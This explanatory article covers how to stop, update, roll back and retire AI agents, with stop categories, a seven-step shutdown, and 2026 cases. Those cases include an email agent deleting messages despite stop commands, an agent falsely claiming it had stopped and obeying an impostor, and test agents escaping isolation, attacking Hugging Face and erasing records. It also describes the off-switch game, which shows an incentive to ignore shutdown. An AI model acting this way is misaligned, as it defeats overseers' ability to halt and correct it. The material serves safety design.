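# Shutting down, updating and retiring AI systems: how the mechanisms fail and how to design them

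## What it takes to stop, change or retire an AI system

Anyone who runs an AI system needs to be able to stop it, change it, return it to an earlier version and eventually retire it. A working system consists of models, programs, accounts and machines, often controlled by several companies, so stopping one part can leave others running. Public debate tends to reduce these tasks to a "kill switch", a term that wrongly suggests one device with one effect.

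The difficulty is greatest with agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them act, for example by sending an email, editing a database or moving money. If an agent misreads an invoice, it pays the wrong supplier, whereas a chatbot would misinform the person who asked.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and instructs the bank to pay. An employee notices that some suppliers are being paid twice, and halts the agent. Halting the agent does not affect the instructions the bank has already received. In a similar hypothetical in a Gulf News opinion article, staff would have to find out whether each payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. Wrong entries in the company's records would also stay wrong until somebody corrected them.

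### The parts of a deployed system

The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and used to compute its output. The operator puts a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, in front of whatever the user writes. Separate models called safety classifiers screen requests or answers and block or divert some of them. With different prompts and classifiers, the same weights can operate under quite different limits. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which were a single model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that passed requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

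To pay an invoice, an AI system needs more than weights, a prompt and classifiers. The model outputs a payment request as text. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the model, reads that text and executes the request using a password, key or other credential that the bank accepts, such as a token. All of this runs on either the company's own hardware or a cloud provider's.

| Part | What halting or changing it does to the invoice agent | What carries on |
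|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unloading them ends new output; replacing them can change behaviour on every task | Payments already sent, tasks already scheduled, copies of the weights on other machines |
| System prompt | Changes the instructions the model receives from then on | The agent's access to the bank, and the harness's execution of any payment request |
| Safety classifiers | Tightening them blocks or diverts more requests | Whatever the classifiers fail to recognise |
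| Harness | Ends execution of the model's requests | Valid credentials, which any other program holding them can still use |
| Credentials | Revoking them makes the bank refuse new requests | The model's output, and access through any other credential |
| Hardware | Cutting power stops everything on those machines at once | Copies elsewhere, instructions already at the bank, half-finished records |

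The harness and the credentials are the most dependable places to stop an AI system. Perez points out that the harness, the program that executes a model's requests, is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it whatever text the model produces. An operator can revoke a key, close an account or sever a connection. A new line in the system prompt is much weaker, because it only adds to the text from which the model computes its answer. In interim guidance on agents issued in August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations not to rely on prompting alone, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC also said that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough. Operators may also have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure that runs the model.

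Revoking a credential does not always end the access it gave. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), ASD's ACSC (the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and then keep using the stored result. If the payment service works that way, it may keep accepting requests after the operator has withdrawn the permission.

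Stopping an agent is also more complicated when other agents act on its output. The agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose approvals other agents rely on. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual job, so nobody has an obvious reason to halt it. If somebody does, the company still has to trace what the other agents did based on its approvals.

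### Safe states, and what happens when the signal fails

A machine can still kill people after it has been stopped. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which would lose pressure without a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, and the air pressure leaked away. In Perez's account, the train began to roll shortly before one in the morning and derailed in the centre of the town, where fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

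The parked train had stopped without reaching a safe state, in which a stopped system does no further harm. A reasonable safe state for the invoice agent would require that no new payment can go out, staff know the status of every payment already sent, and a clerk can take over the bills due that day.

Designers also have to decide what a system does when it loses a signal, power or authorization. A fail-closed system stops, while a fail-open system keeps running. Many process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, are designed to fail closed, so that loss of power or signal drives the process to its safe state. Perez notes that this is the dominant industry practice but that the relevant standard doesn't require it. Railways had a version of the rule in the nineteenth century. Crews warned approaching trains with detonators, small charges clipped to the rail that exploded when a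 wheel passed over them. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who heard the explosion and then saw no further signal had to treat the missing signal as a danger signal.

Suppose the company requires a separate approval service to confirm every large payment, and the service goes offline. A fail-closed harness holds the payment, and a fail-open harness sends it. Failing closed means that every fault in the approval service delays suppliers' money. That delay is usually worth accepting for invoices, but failing closed would be a bad choice wherever an abrupt halt is itself dangerous. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer by default, and that agents keep partial functions when others fail. The agent here could follow both recommendations by continuing to read and match invoices after losing the ability to pay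 them.

Makers of industrial machinery have a more exact vocabulary for the manner of stopping. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which a robot manufacturer summarises in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*:

- Category 0: immediate removal of power.
- Category 1: an orderly, controlled stop, with power removed once the machine is at rest.
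- Category 2: a controlled stop that leaves the power on afterwards.

A related standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop, which a single human action must be able to trigger and which must override the machine's other functions. According to Schneider Electric, the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine. Category 0 cuts the machine's power, but the machine may coast for a while, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of its zone of operation until it has come to rest. Category 2 is used for changing operating modes and is not permitted for a shutdown in the event of danger, according to *Stop Category* by the sensor maker wenglor.

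The categories are a useful analogy for software. Cutting the invoice agent's network connection resembles category 0. It is quick, but it may leave a completed payment unrecorded in the ledger. In a category 1 stop, the agent would accept no new invoices, the harness would finish or cancel the ones in progress and record the results, and the operator would then revoke the credentials. Pausing the agent while its bank session stays open resembles category 2. A pause is convenient for maintenance, but it is a poor response to suspected misbehavior because the agent keeps its ability to make payments.

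### Four kinds of stop and two ways to get it wrong

Stopping an AI system takes a technical means of doing so, someone with the authority to stop it and a reason to use that authority. Perez compares four kinds of stop, asking of each what can technically be halted, who may halt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. He also coded some 1,400 AI incidents and surveyed forty governance instruments.

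The simplest case is an escalator, where anyone nearby can see the hazard and anyone may press the red stop button. A process plant has to be shut down in sequence, because an abrupt halt can set off a runaway reaction or a toxic release. The authority to shut it down therefore belongs to trained operators who follow written steps in order. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown and left the authority to order one with the qualified operator in charge of the unit.

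Stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. A passenger alarm on a modern carriage applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

Perez's fourth kind is agentic AI. The developer, the company using the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it. Unlike an escalator or a reactor, a sufficiently capable agent may also act to prevent itself from being stopped. Even an agent that doesn't resist can be hard to stop. The company has to stop the invoice agent in an orderly sequence because payments are still being processed, and it has to coordinate with a bank it does not control.

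Any stop mechanism may go unused when it is needed, or be used when it should not be. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Briefly News's *Why Is Nobody Helping?* (2026) reports the transit authority's finding that the escalator had no mechanical fault.

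The authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that they could use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead pressed the button and that the rider injured a hand. The campaign may have helped, but one incident with a bystander so close is weak evidence.

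Wrongful use of an emergency stop is less dramatic but also does damage. A sudden stop can throw escalator riders off their feet, so Washington's transit authority, fearing pranksters, long avoided publicising its stop buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. The British rail operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay, according to figures Perez cites.

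People can also fail to use a shutdown mechanism because they misunderstand what is happening. In 2014, control room staff at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed alarms to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The release of toxic gas killed four workers. One remedy is to make stopping the default when people do nothing. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, under which the activity should pause unless responders establish that the alert is false within thirty minutes of being paged. This applies fail-closed design to a human decision, and it will cause some unnecessary halts.

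### Updates, rollback and retirement

A halt usually gives time for a repair. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. An AI system's repairs arrive through its update channel, the path by which new weights, prompts, code or settings reach a running system. Such a channel can reach a huge number of systems. Perez cites the 2023 recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update, sent over the air, that added driver monitoring and restrictions while every car stayed on the road.

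A faulty update can spread just as far, so careful operators use a staged rollout, giving the update to a small share of machines or users first and widening it only if checks pass. The company might let a new version of its agent handle one office's invoices for a week and have a clerk compare the results. This would catch faults that show up early and often, but miss an error that appears only in the year-end accounts. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a related practice, in which the operator expands what the agent may do in steps. The agent might first read invoices, later propose payments and eventually make them, and lose some of that freedom again if it fails.

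Rollback is the operator's deliberate return to an earlier version. It works only if the operator has kept that version in full, because an agent's behaviour depends on the combination of weights, prompt, harness code and settings. Rollback restores only the software, so if an agent has paid suppliers twice, rolling it back does not recover the money. The ability to reinstall old versions also exposes a system to rollback attacks, in which an attacker makes it accept an old version with known flaws.

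Signing protects against forged updates. The publisher attaches a cryptographic proof that the file came from the holder of a given key and that nobody has altered it since, and the receiving system rejects files that fail the check. The check does not assess the quality or safety of the update, so a signed update that contains a programmer's mistake will still install, as will a malicious file signed with a stolen key.

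Retirement, the permanent withdrawal of a model or agent from use, requires the same inventory of parts as an emergency halt. The company would have to cancel scheduled payments, revoke the agent's credentials and move its unfinished work to someone else. Deleting its own copy of the weights would not affect copies that other firms run. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to keep a registry of authorised agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key missing from the list. That comparison would reveal an agent that was still running after the company believed it had been retired.

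### Who controls the update channel

Most stop mechanisms in an AI system are software, stored as files or settings. An update can replace the code that obeys a halt command, the list of people who may issue one, or the rule that holds unapproved payments. Whoever controls the update channel can therefore remove a stop mechanism, by mistake or on purpose. The system may keep working normally, so the loss may go unnoticed until somebody tries to halt it.

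ASD's ACSC and its partners give an example of how this could happen. A company gives an agent broad write access to its computers so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. They also describe the reverse failure, in which an agent with the goal of maximising uptime disables security updates because they require reboots.

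The agencies' remedies include barring agents from changing their own privileges and keeping logs where agents cannot write to them. These measures limit the agent, but they do much less against an attacker or a careless engineer who has legitimate control of the channel. The operator also cannot simply block all changes to the stop mechanism, since it may have faults that need repair. But the company can keep at least one stop mechanism entirely outside the channel. For example, if its bank can freeze the account when a named employee calls, the payments stop whichever version of the agent is running.

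## Stopping AI agents: an ignored command, an impostor's command and the 2026 Hugging Face attack

Three cases from 2026 show how stopping an agent can go wrong. In February an agent kept deleting a researcher's email after she told it to stop. A study from the same month describes an agent that accepted a shutdown command from an impostor. In July several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion without finding out who was running the agents.

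### The agent that went on deleting email

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out an agent that managed her email. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model of the user's choice to accounts, files and messaging apps. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent did well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her larger main inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini desktop "like I was defusing a bomb" and stopped it there. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

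These details come from Yue's own posts, and public records of the incident differ slightly. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only a reported attempt by the agent to delete the emails despite stop commands.

The instruction to wait was probably lost during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the harness compresses the earlier text and continues from the shorter version. If the shorter version omits "don't action until I tell you to", the model's input no longer contains any instruction against deletion. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue suggested her main inbox was too large for the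 agent, which would fit this explanation.

The NCSC's interim guidance warns of the same problem. According to Turner, it tells organisations to consider whether compression could remove important constraints, and says they may need to repeat critical instructions. Repeating instructions makes their loss less likely, but a harness that blocked every deletion until the user clicked a button would not depend on the model's memory.

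Compaction probably doesn't explain why Yue's later stop messages failed, because they were new. The public accounts don't establish what happened to them, but there are two plausible explanations. A message may arrive while the harness is executing a series of deletions, and not reach the model until they finish. Or it may reach the model but influence it less than other text does. Unless a harness is programmed to treat "stop" as a special command, it adds the word to the model's input, alongside the original task, the record of work in progress and any standing instructions. The model usually stops in response, but it isn't guaranteed to.

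OpenClaw puts several files of standing instructions into the model's input on every turn, which gives those instructions particular weight. Before the incident, Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in her agent's files. She said afterwards that she might have missed something.

An agent can also report that it has stopped when it hasn't. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. One agent, Ash, posted more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again each time somebody new addressed it. Ash could not mute incoming messages or halt its own processing, so its statements in the chat were no evidence that it had stopped. Yue's dash to the computer worked because ending the process there did not depend on what the model produced next.

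### The agent that obeyed an impostor

Ash also accepted a stop command that it should have refused. Each agent in the study had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. A researcher who didn't own Ash asked it for sensitive information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. Ash refused again because the account's permanent Discord ID didn't match Chris's.

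The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange, and it accepted the impostor as its owner based only on the display name. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. The paper is inconsistent about the shutdown. Its summary lists system shutdown among the requests Ash carried out, but a screenshot caption mentions only that Ash began preparing for one.

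Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check the ID in any channel. They call this a partial fix, partly because other services may not offer a stable ID. This approach also relies on the model to do the check, and these agents could edit their own instruction files. A more dependable design would put the check in the harness, where an ordinary program would compare the sender's account with a list of authorised people before passing on any command. The agent would have no permission to change the list.

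Another researcher took Ash out of service without impersonating anyone. Ash had published this researcher's name without consent, and the researcher rejected one remedy after another until Ash agreed to leave the server and began turning other users away. More than an hour later, its owner reversed this with a single message. In a separate test, a researcher planted instructions in a document that Ash consulted, and Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down. A stop mechanism that accepts commands from anyone in a chat will therefore also accept them from a manipulated agent.

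The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because it describes selected cases from a handful of agents, and Ash ran on only one model, Kimi K2.5. But one successful impersonation is enough to show that an agent's own judgment of who is speaking is weak authentication.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its research models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Agents in the test escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Perez cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

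OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scoring program worked.

OpenAI's report gives most of the dates for what followed:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | OpenAI's agents prepare and carry out the attack. |
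| 16 | Hugging Face, which has stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, discloses it. |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity linked to the test. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face. |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company again. It ends processes, blocks the test from running and cuts network access. |
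| 23 | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down all work using this family of research models. OpenAI locks down the weights. |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model at issue, and of models derived from it. |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which it had missed. |

OpenAI therefore first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how it learned otherwise. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. The two companies had been investigating the same incident from opposite sides.

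Hugging Face could revoke credentials and expel the intruders from its own systems, but it couldn't end a process on OpenAI's computers, and it didn't know whom to ask. OpenAI's tests meanwhile continued. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, agents running a different model used material left behind by the earlier activity to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

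OpenAI could probably have stopped its agents sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the underlying behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. OpenAI also ran an automated review system from its customer products on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The test was done in hindsight and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, but it suggests that there were grounds to halt the agents before an outside company noticed the damage.

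Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The public depends largely on OpenAI's own report for the missed warnings before that week and the shutdown after it.

The July halt covered one family of models, its derivatives and the test in which the attack began. OpenAI kept that test disabled and did not automatically allow less risky cybersecurity tests to resume. It decides for each workload whether a model may run again, with limits on network access and prompts, and with monitoring and review.

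### The steps of a full stop

Yue could stop her agent by reaching one computer. After OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, it took nine days to shut down the last checkpoint it has reported. An operator who plans the steps of a shutdown in advance will complete it faster.

The NCSC published its interim guidance on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and expects to replace it with formal guidance later. It says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. An international meeting of AI scientists, officials and developers in Singapore in May 2026 led to a broader principle, interruptibility, which says that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so.

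A full stop that meets both standards has seven steps:

1. End the process. The operator terminates the harness from outside the chat, at the machine or through the hosting service. Many programs run under a supervisor that restarts them after a crash, so the operator has to disable that too.
2. Revoke the credentials. The operator also has to close any sessions that are still open and look for accounts that the agent created for itself. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made.
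3. Cut network access and the link to the model. The network cut contains any program still running. Without the link to the model, a surviving copy of the harness can't obtain new output.
4. Cancel queued work. This covers scheduled tasks, unsent emails and pending payments, including any that other companies hold.
5. Find child processes, the programs and further agents that the first agent started. They may run on other machines under other names. OpenAI's responders terminated six groups of running programs that its models had created.
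6. Preserve the logs. Investigators need the agent's transcripts, records of network traffic and a copy of each affected machine.
7. Verify silence. The operator watches the accounts, the network and outside services for any further activity, and tests whether the old credentials still work.

The operator should carry out the first three steps together, within seconds, and ideally with one prepared command. Their order can change with the situation. If several copies of an agent share one credential, revoking it may stop all of them before anyone has found the machines they run on. If an abrupt halt would do harm, the operator has to bring the system to a safe state first.

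Preserving evidence has to begin earlier than its place on the list suggests, because deleting a machine in the fifth step would destroy anything held only in its memory. For example, when Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files, the text of the current session still contained them, so a copy of the files alone would not have included the names.

The NCSC also recommends making logs immutable where possible, a precaution supported by OpenAI's finding that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of what they had done.

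The agent's schedule determines how long the operator has to watch. By default, OpenClaw starts a new turn every thirty minutes with an instruction to check for anything that needs attention. It can also run tasks at fixed times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. Ten minutes without activity is therefore weak evidence that the agent has stopped. An operator can inspect and clear the schedule or keep watching until the longest interval has passed.

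None of these steps repairs the damage. Under the guidance that accompanies the Singapore principle, whoever controls the agent's execution environment is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects there. Depending on the arrangement, this may be the company using the agent, the platform that hosts it, or both.

The same guidance tells developers to put stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model reads its input and produces its next action. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives similar advice for OpenClaw, recommending that stop mechanisms run on separate systems that the agent can't tamper with. This separation also guards against deliberate interference by agents, which has occurred in some experiments on resistance to shutdown. In the July incident, the agents gained administrator access to some of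 the infrastructure they were running on, so they might have been able to tamper with any stop mechanism on those machines.

A full stop is also too drastic a response to use for every suspicion. IBM has proposed a "containment ladder", in which an operator first limits how often an agent may use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and terminates the agent only in critical cases. The milder steps let responders act on weak evidence. On 19 July, for example, OpenAI's staff had an alert about unusual activity but no explanation for it. A slowed agent still has access, however, and a capable one may do serious damage with a few actions.

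### Testing the stop in advance

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill to test whether these steps work before an organisation needs them. The organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer access any systems and has stopped all activity. The agent gets no access to real systems until it passes.

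The article argues that agents that work together must be drilled together. It cites the July incident, where testing agents one at a time could have missed what they could do as a group. A team is also harder to stop, because one agent may hold a credential that another passed to it, or resume a task that a halted agent left in a shared queue.

The company with the invoice agent might run a drill with a dummy bank account. Staff would let the agent start a batch of payments, schedule another for the next hour and hand part of the work to a second agent. They would then order a stop in the middle of the batch, check whether the revoked credentials still worked and record when the last instruction reached the bank. The drill would show how many minutes the stop took and what kept running.

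Staff should first confirm that scheduled tasks run. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, software bugs often kept such tasks from starting, and an agent with these bugs would appear to pass the drill for the wrong reason. The company would also need to repeat the drill after changing the harness or giving the agent a new account.

Checking whether an agent has lost access is more informative than checking whether it obeys a command to stop. A model that stops when told to in a drill may not stop in the middle of a different task, as Yue found when she moved from a test inbox to her real one. Revoking a bank credential has the same effect in a drill as in real use.

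### Who may stop an agent

Perez found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 real incidents he retained for analysis, which two language models had coded. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for agentic systems.

Who has the authority to stop an AI agent is still unsettled. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, written after the Hugging Face attack had prompted a bill in Congress, asks who gets to shut off AI that is part of a company's business software. It could be the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. The vendor can stop the model for every customer at once but may not know which of them depend on it. The customer knows its own operations but may control only its own accounts.

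The NCSC wants named individuals or groups to be responsible for an agent's activity. Commenting on the guidance in Professional Security, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says somebody has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting", and asks who would do it at two in the morning. For organisations without a good answer, the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

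If anyone could stop an agent, a fast response would be more likely, but a prankster, a competitor or a hijacked agent could also halt a company's payments. Strict authentication prevents this but can delay the stop while the damage continues, for example if a manager has lost a security token or the login service has failed in the same incident. Yue's delay had a different cause. She was the rightful owner but had no remote stop mechanism that bypassed the model.

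A sensible compromise is to require more proof of identity for some commands than for others. Many employees could have the power to pause the invoice agent, since a wrongful pause only delays some payments and a manager can soon reverse it. Restarting the agent, deleting its files or transferring control would require stronger proof, perhaps from two people. In *Agents of Chaos*, the impostor used the same false name to get Ash to accept the shutdown command, delete files and hand over administrative control. Under separate rules, a false name could at worst cause an interruption.

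Most of the delay from authentication is also avoidable. Staff can log in to a stop console at the start of a shift, or carry a device that has already proved their identity. The console should have a fallback that doesn't use the company's main login system. It has to send its command to the harness or the hosting service, because a message to the model could fail as Yue's did.

Expiring credentials can cut off an agent's access without anyone having to act. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials with the shortest practical lifetime. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular made a similar suggestion to IT Brew, comparing expiring credentials to a ticking clock. If credentials last an hour and only a human can renew them, an unattended agent loses its access within the hour. An agent can delete hundreds of emails in that time, so expiry can back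 up a manual stop but can't replace it.

The people an agent harms may have no authority over it. Hugging Face had the best evidence of the attack but did not know whom to contact. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for others to attribute, for example with network addresses that can be looked up or identifying information in outgoing messages. If the agents' traffic had carried such a label, Hugging Face might have reached OpenAI days earlier. Labels will not help with traffic that leaves by an unapproved route, and an operator still has to check any report it receives, because a rival could send a false one.

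### Halting an agent that somebody else runs

A website owner under attack may want to halt an unknown agent without waiting for its operator. One idea is to put text on a web page that makes any misbehaving agent stop when it reads the page. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test this. It contains 550 prompts that give web-browsing agents harmful tasks, such as harassment or collecting personal data, and 250 harmless tasks for comparison. They placed four kinds of stop text on pages the agents visited and measured how often an agent halted on reading the text, before taking any harmful action. They left out runs in which the agent had already refused the task on its own.

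The best of the four texts halted agents in 47 percent of those runs on average, and in 98 percent with one model and one type of agent. Averaged across all four texts, the rate ranged from 9 percent for Gemma 4 to 46 percent for GPT-5.2. With another model, Grok 4.3, the best text halted the agent in 71 percent of all runs, but in 31 percent when the system prompt included an instruction to ignore such signals. Whoever runs a malicious agent also writes its system prompt, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the text would work against a determined attacker.

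The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. Without a stop text, an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 79 percent of the harmless tasks. The share fell to 22 percent with the text that worked best on average, and to below 2 percent with two of the others. A shop that used such a text on every page would block customers' shopping agents along with attackers' agents.

Real agents may halt even less often than these results suggest, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that began a task saw the signal. A real agent might never visit the page, or might read it in a form that leaves out the text. They ran each test once, and only on web agents.

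They suggest placing the text only where misuse would do the most harm, such as on account settings and payment pages. In the longer run, they favour an authenticated channel that lets website operators set limits agents must obey. An attacker could build an agent that ignores the channel, so operators would still need a way to block its access, as Hugging Face did.

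## Whether an AI agent has reason to accept shutdown

A stop mechanism outside the model protects an operator only as long as the agent can't defeat it. It would be more dependable if the agent also had no reason to try. Whether the agent has a reason depends on its objective, and most objectives are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running.

Suppose the invoice agent's goal is to pay as many invoices correctly as it can. If staff halt it at noon, it will pay none in the afternoon, so preventing the halt would serve its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expressed this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This reason to avoid shutdown arises even if nobody programs a survival instinct into the agent.

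Theorists usually describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. They assume the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Saying that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that the first has a higher number. Today's language models fit this description loosely at best, so the results below suggest what could go wrong but don't predict what a particular model will do.

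*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that meets three requirements. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, it doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and it otherwise does its work competently. The third requirement makes the problem hard, since a useless machine could easily meet the other two.

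### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. The robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible, but it is unsure what U is. It has three choices:

- Act at once and bypass the human, which yields E[U], the expected value of the action.
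- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and defer to the human, who either allows it or switches the robot off. If the human never errs, this yields E[max(U, 0)], because the human blocks the action whenever U is negative.

Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes can't be worse for the agent than acting at once or not acting, since the human allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones, which then count as zero. For example, suppose a payment is worth +10 if the invoice is genuine and −20 if it is a duplicate, and the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is genuine. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and not paying has a value of 0. Deferring to a clerk who always spots duplicates has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

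Now suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that the invoice is genuine. Paying at once yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9, so the advantage of deferring shrinks to 0.2. If the clerk also makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time, deferring yields 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20 = 9.395, and the agent prefers to pay at once.

| Chance the invoice is genuine | Clerk's error rate | Pay at once | Switch off | Defer |
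|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.395 |

The unsure agent should defer unless the clerk errs more than about 43 percent of the time. For the confident agent, the limit is about 2 percent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

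Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the human's decisions track the value of the action. The second term is large when the agent expects a lot to be at stake and the human is likely to override it.

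The formula implies that an agent should ignore the off switch when its task is clear and the person pressing the switch is a poor judge of that task. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should keep driving if the toddler presses the switch. This implication is uncomfortable because an overconfident agent would ignore a competent operator in the same way.

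Making agents too uncertain about what people want makes them ineffective, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of effectiveness grows with the number of actions an agent can choose between. They recommend that designers represent the agent's real uncertainty as accurately as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) later extended their analysis to any pattern of belief and human error.

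Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games and found support for modelling uncertainty. An agent that kept only a single best guess of the human's preferences never deferred, while agents with even a rough estimate of their own uncertainty sometimes did. They also criticise a common way of training language models, in which people have to pick the better of two answers. A person who finds two answers impossible to compare may choose differently from day to day and so look unreliable, which weakens the agent's reason to defer. Letting people say they can't choose would remove this source of apparent error.

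The game is also limited because the human's decision is the agent's only source of new information. If the agent could learn about U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work.

### Learning without a bias against interruption

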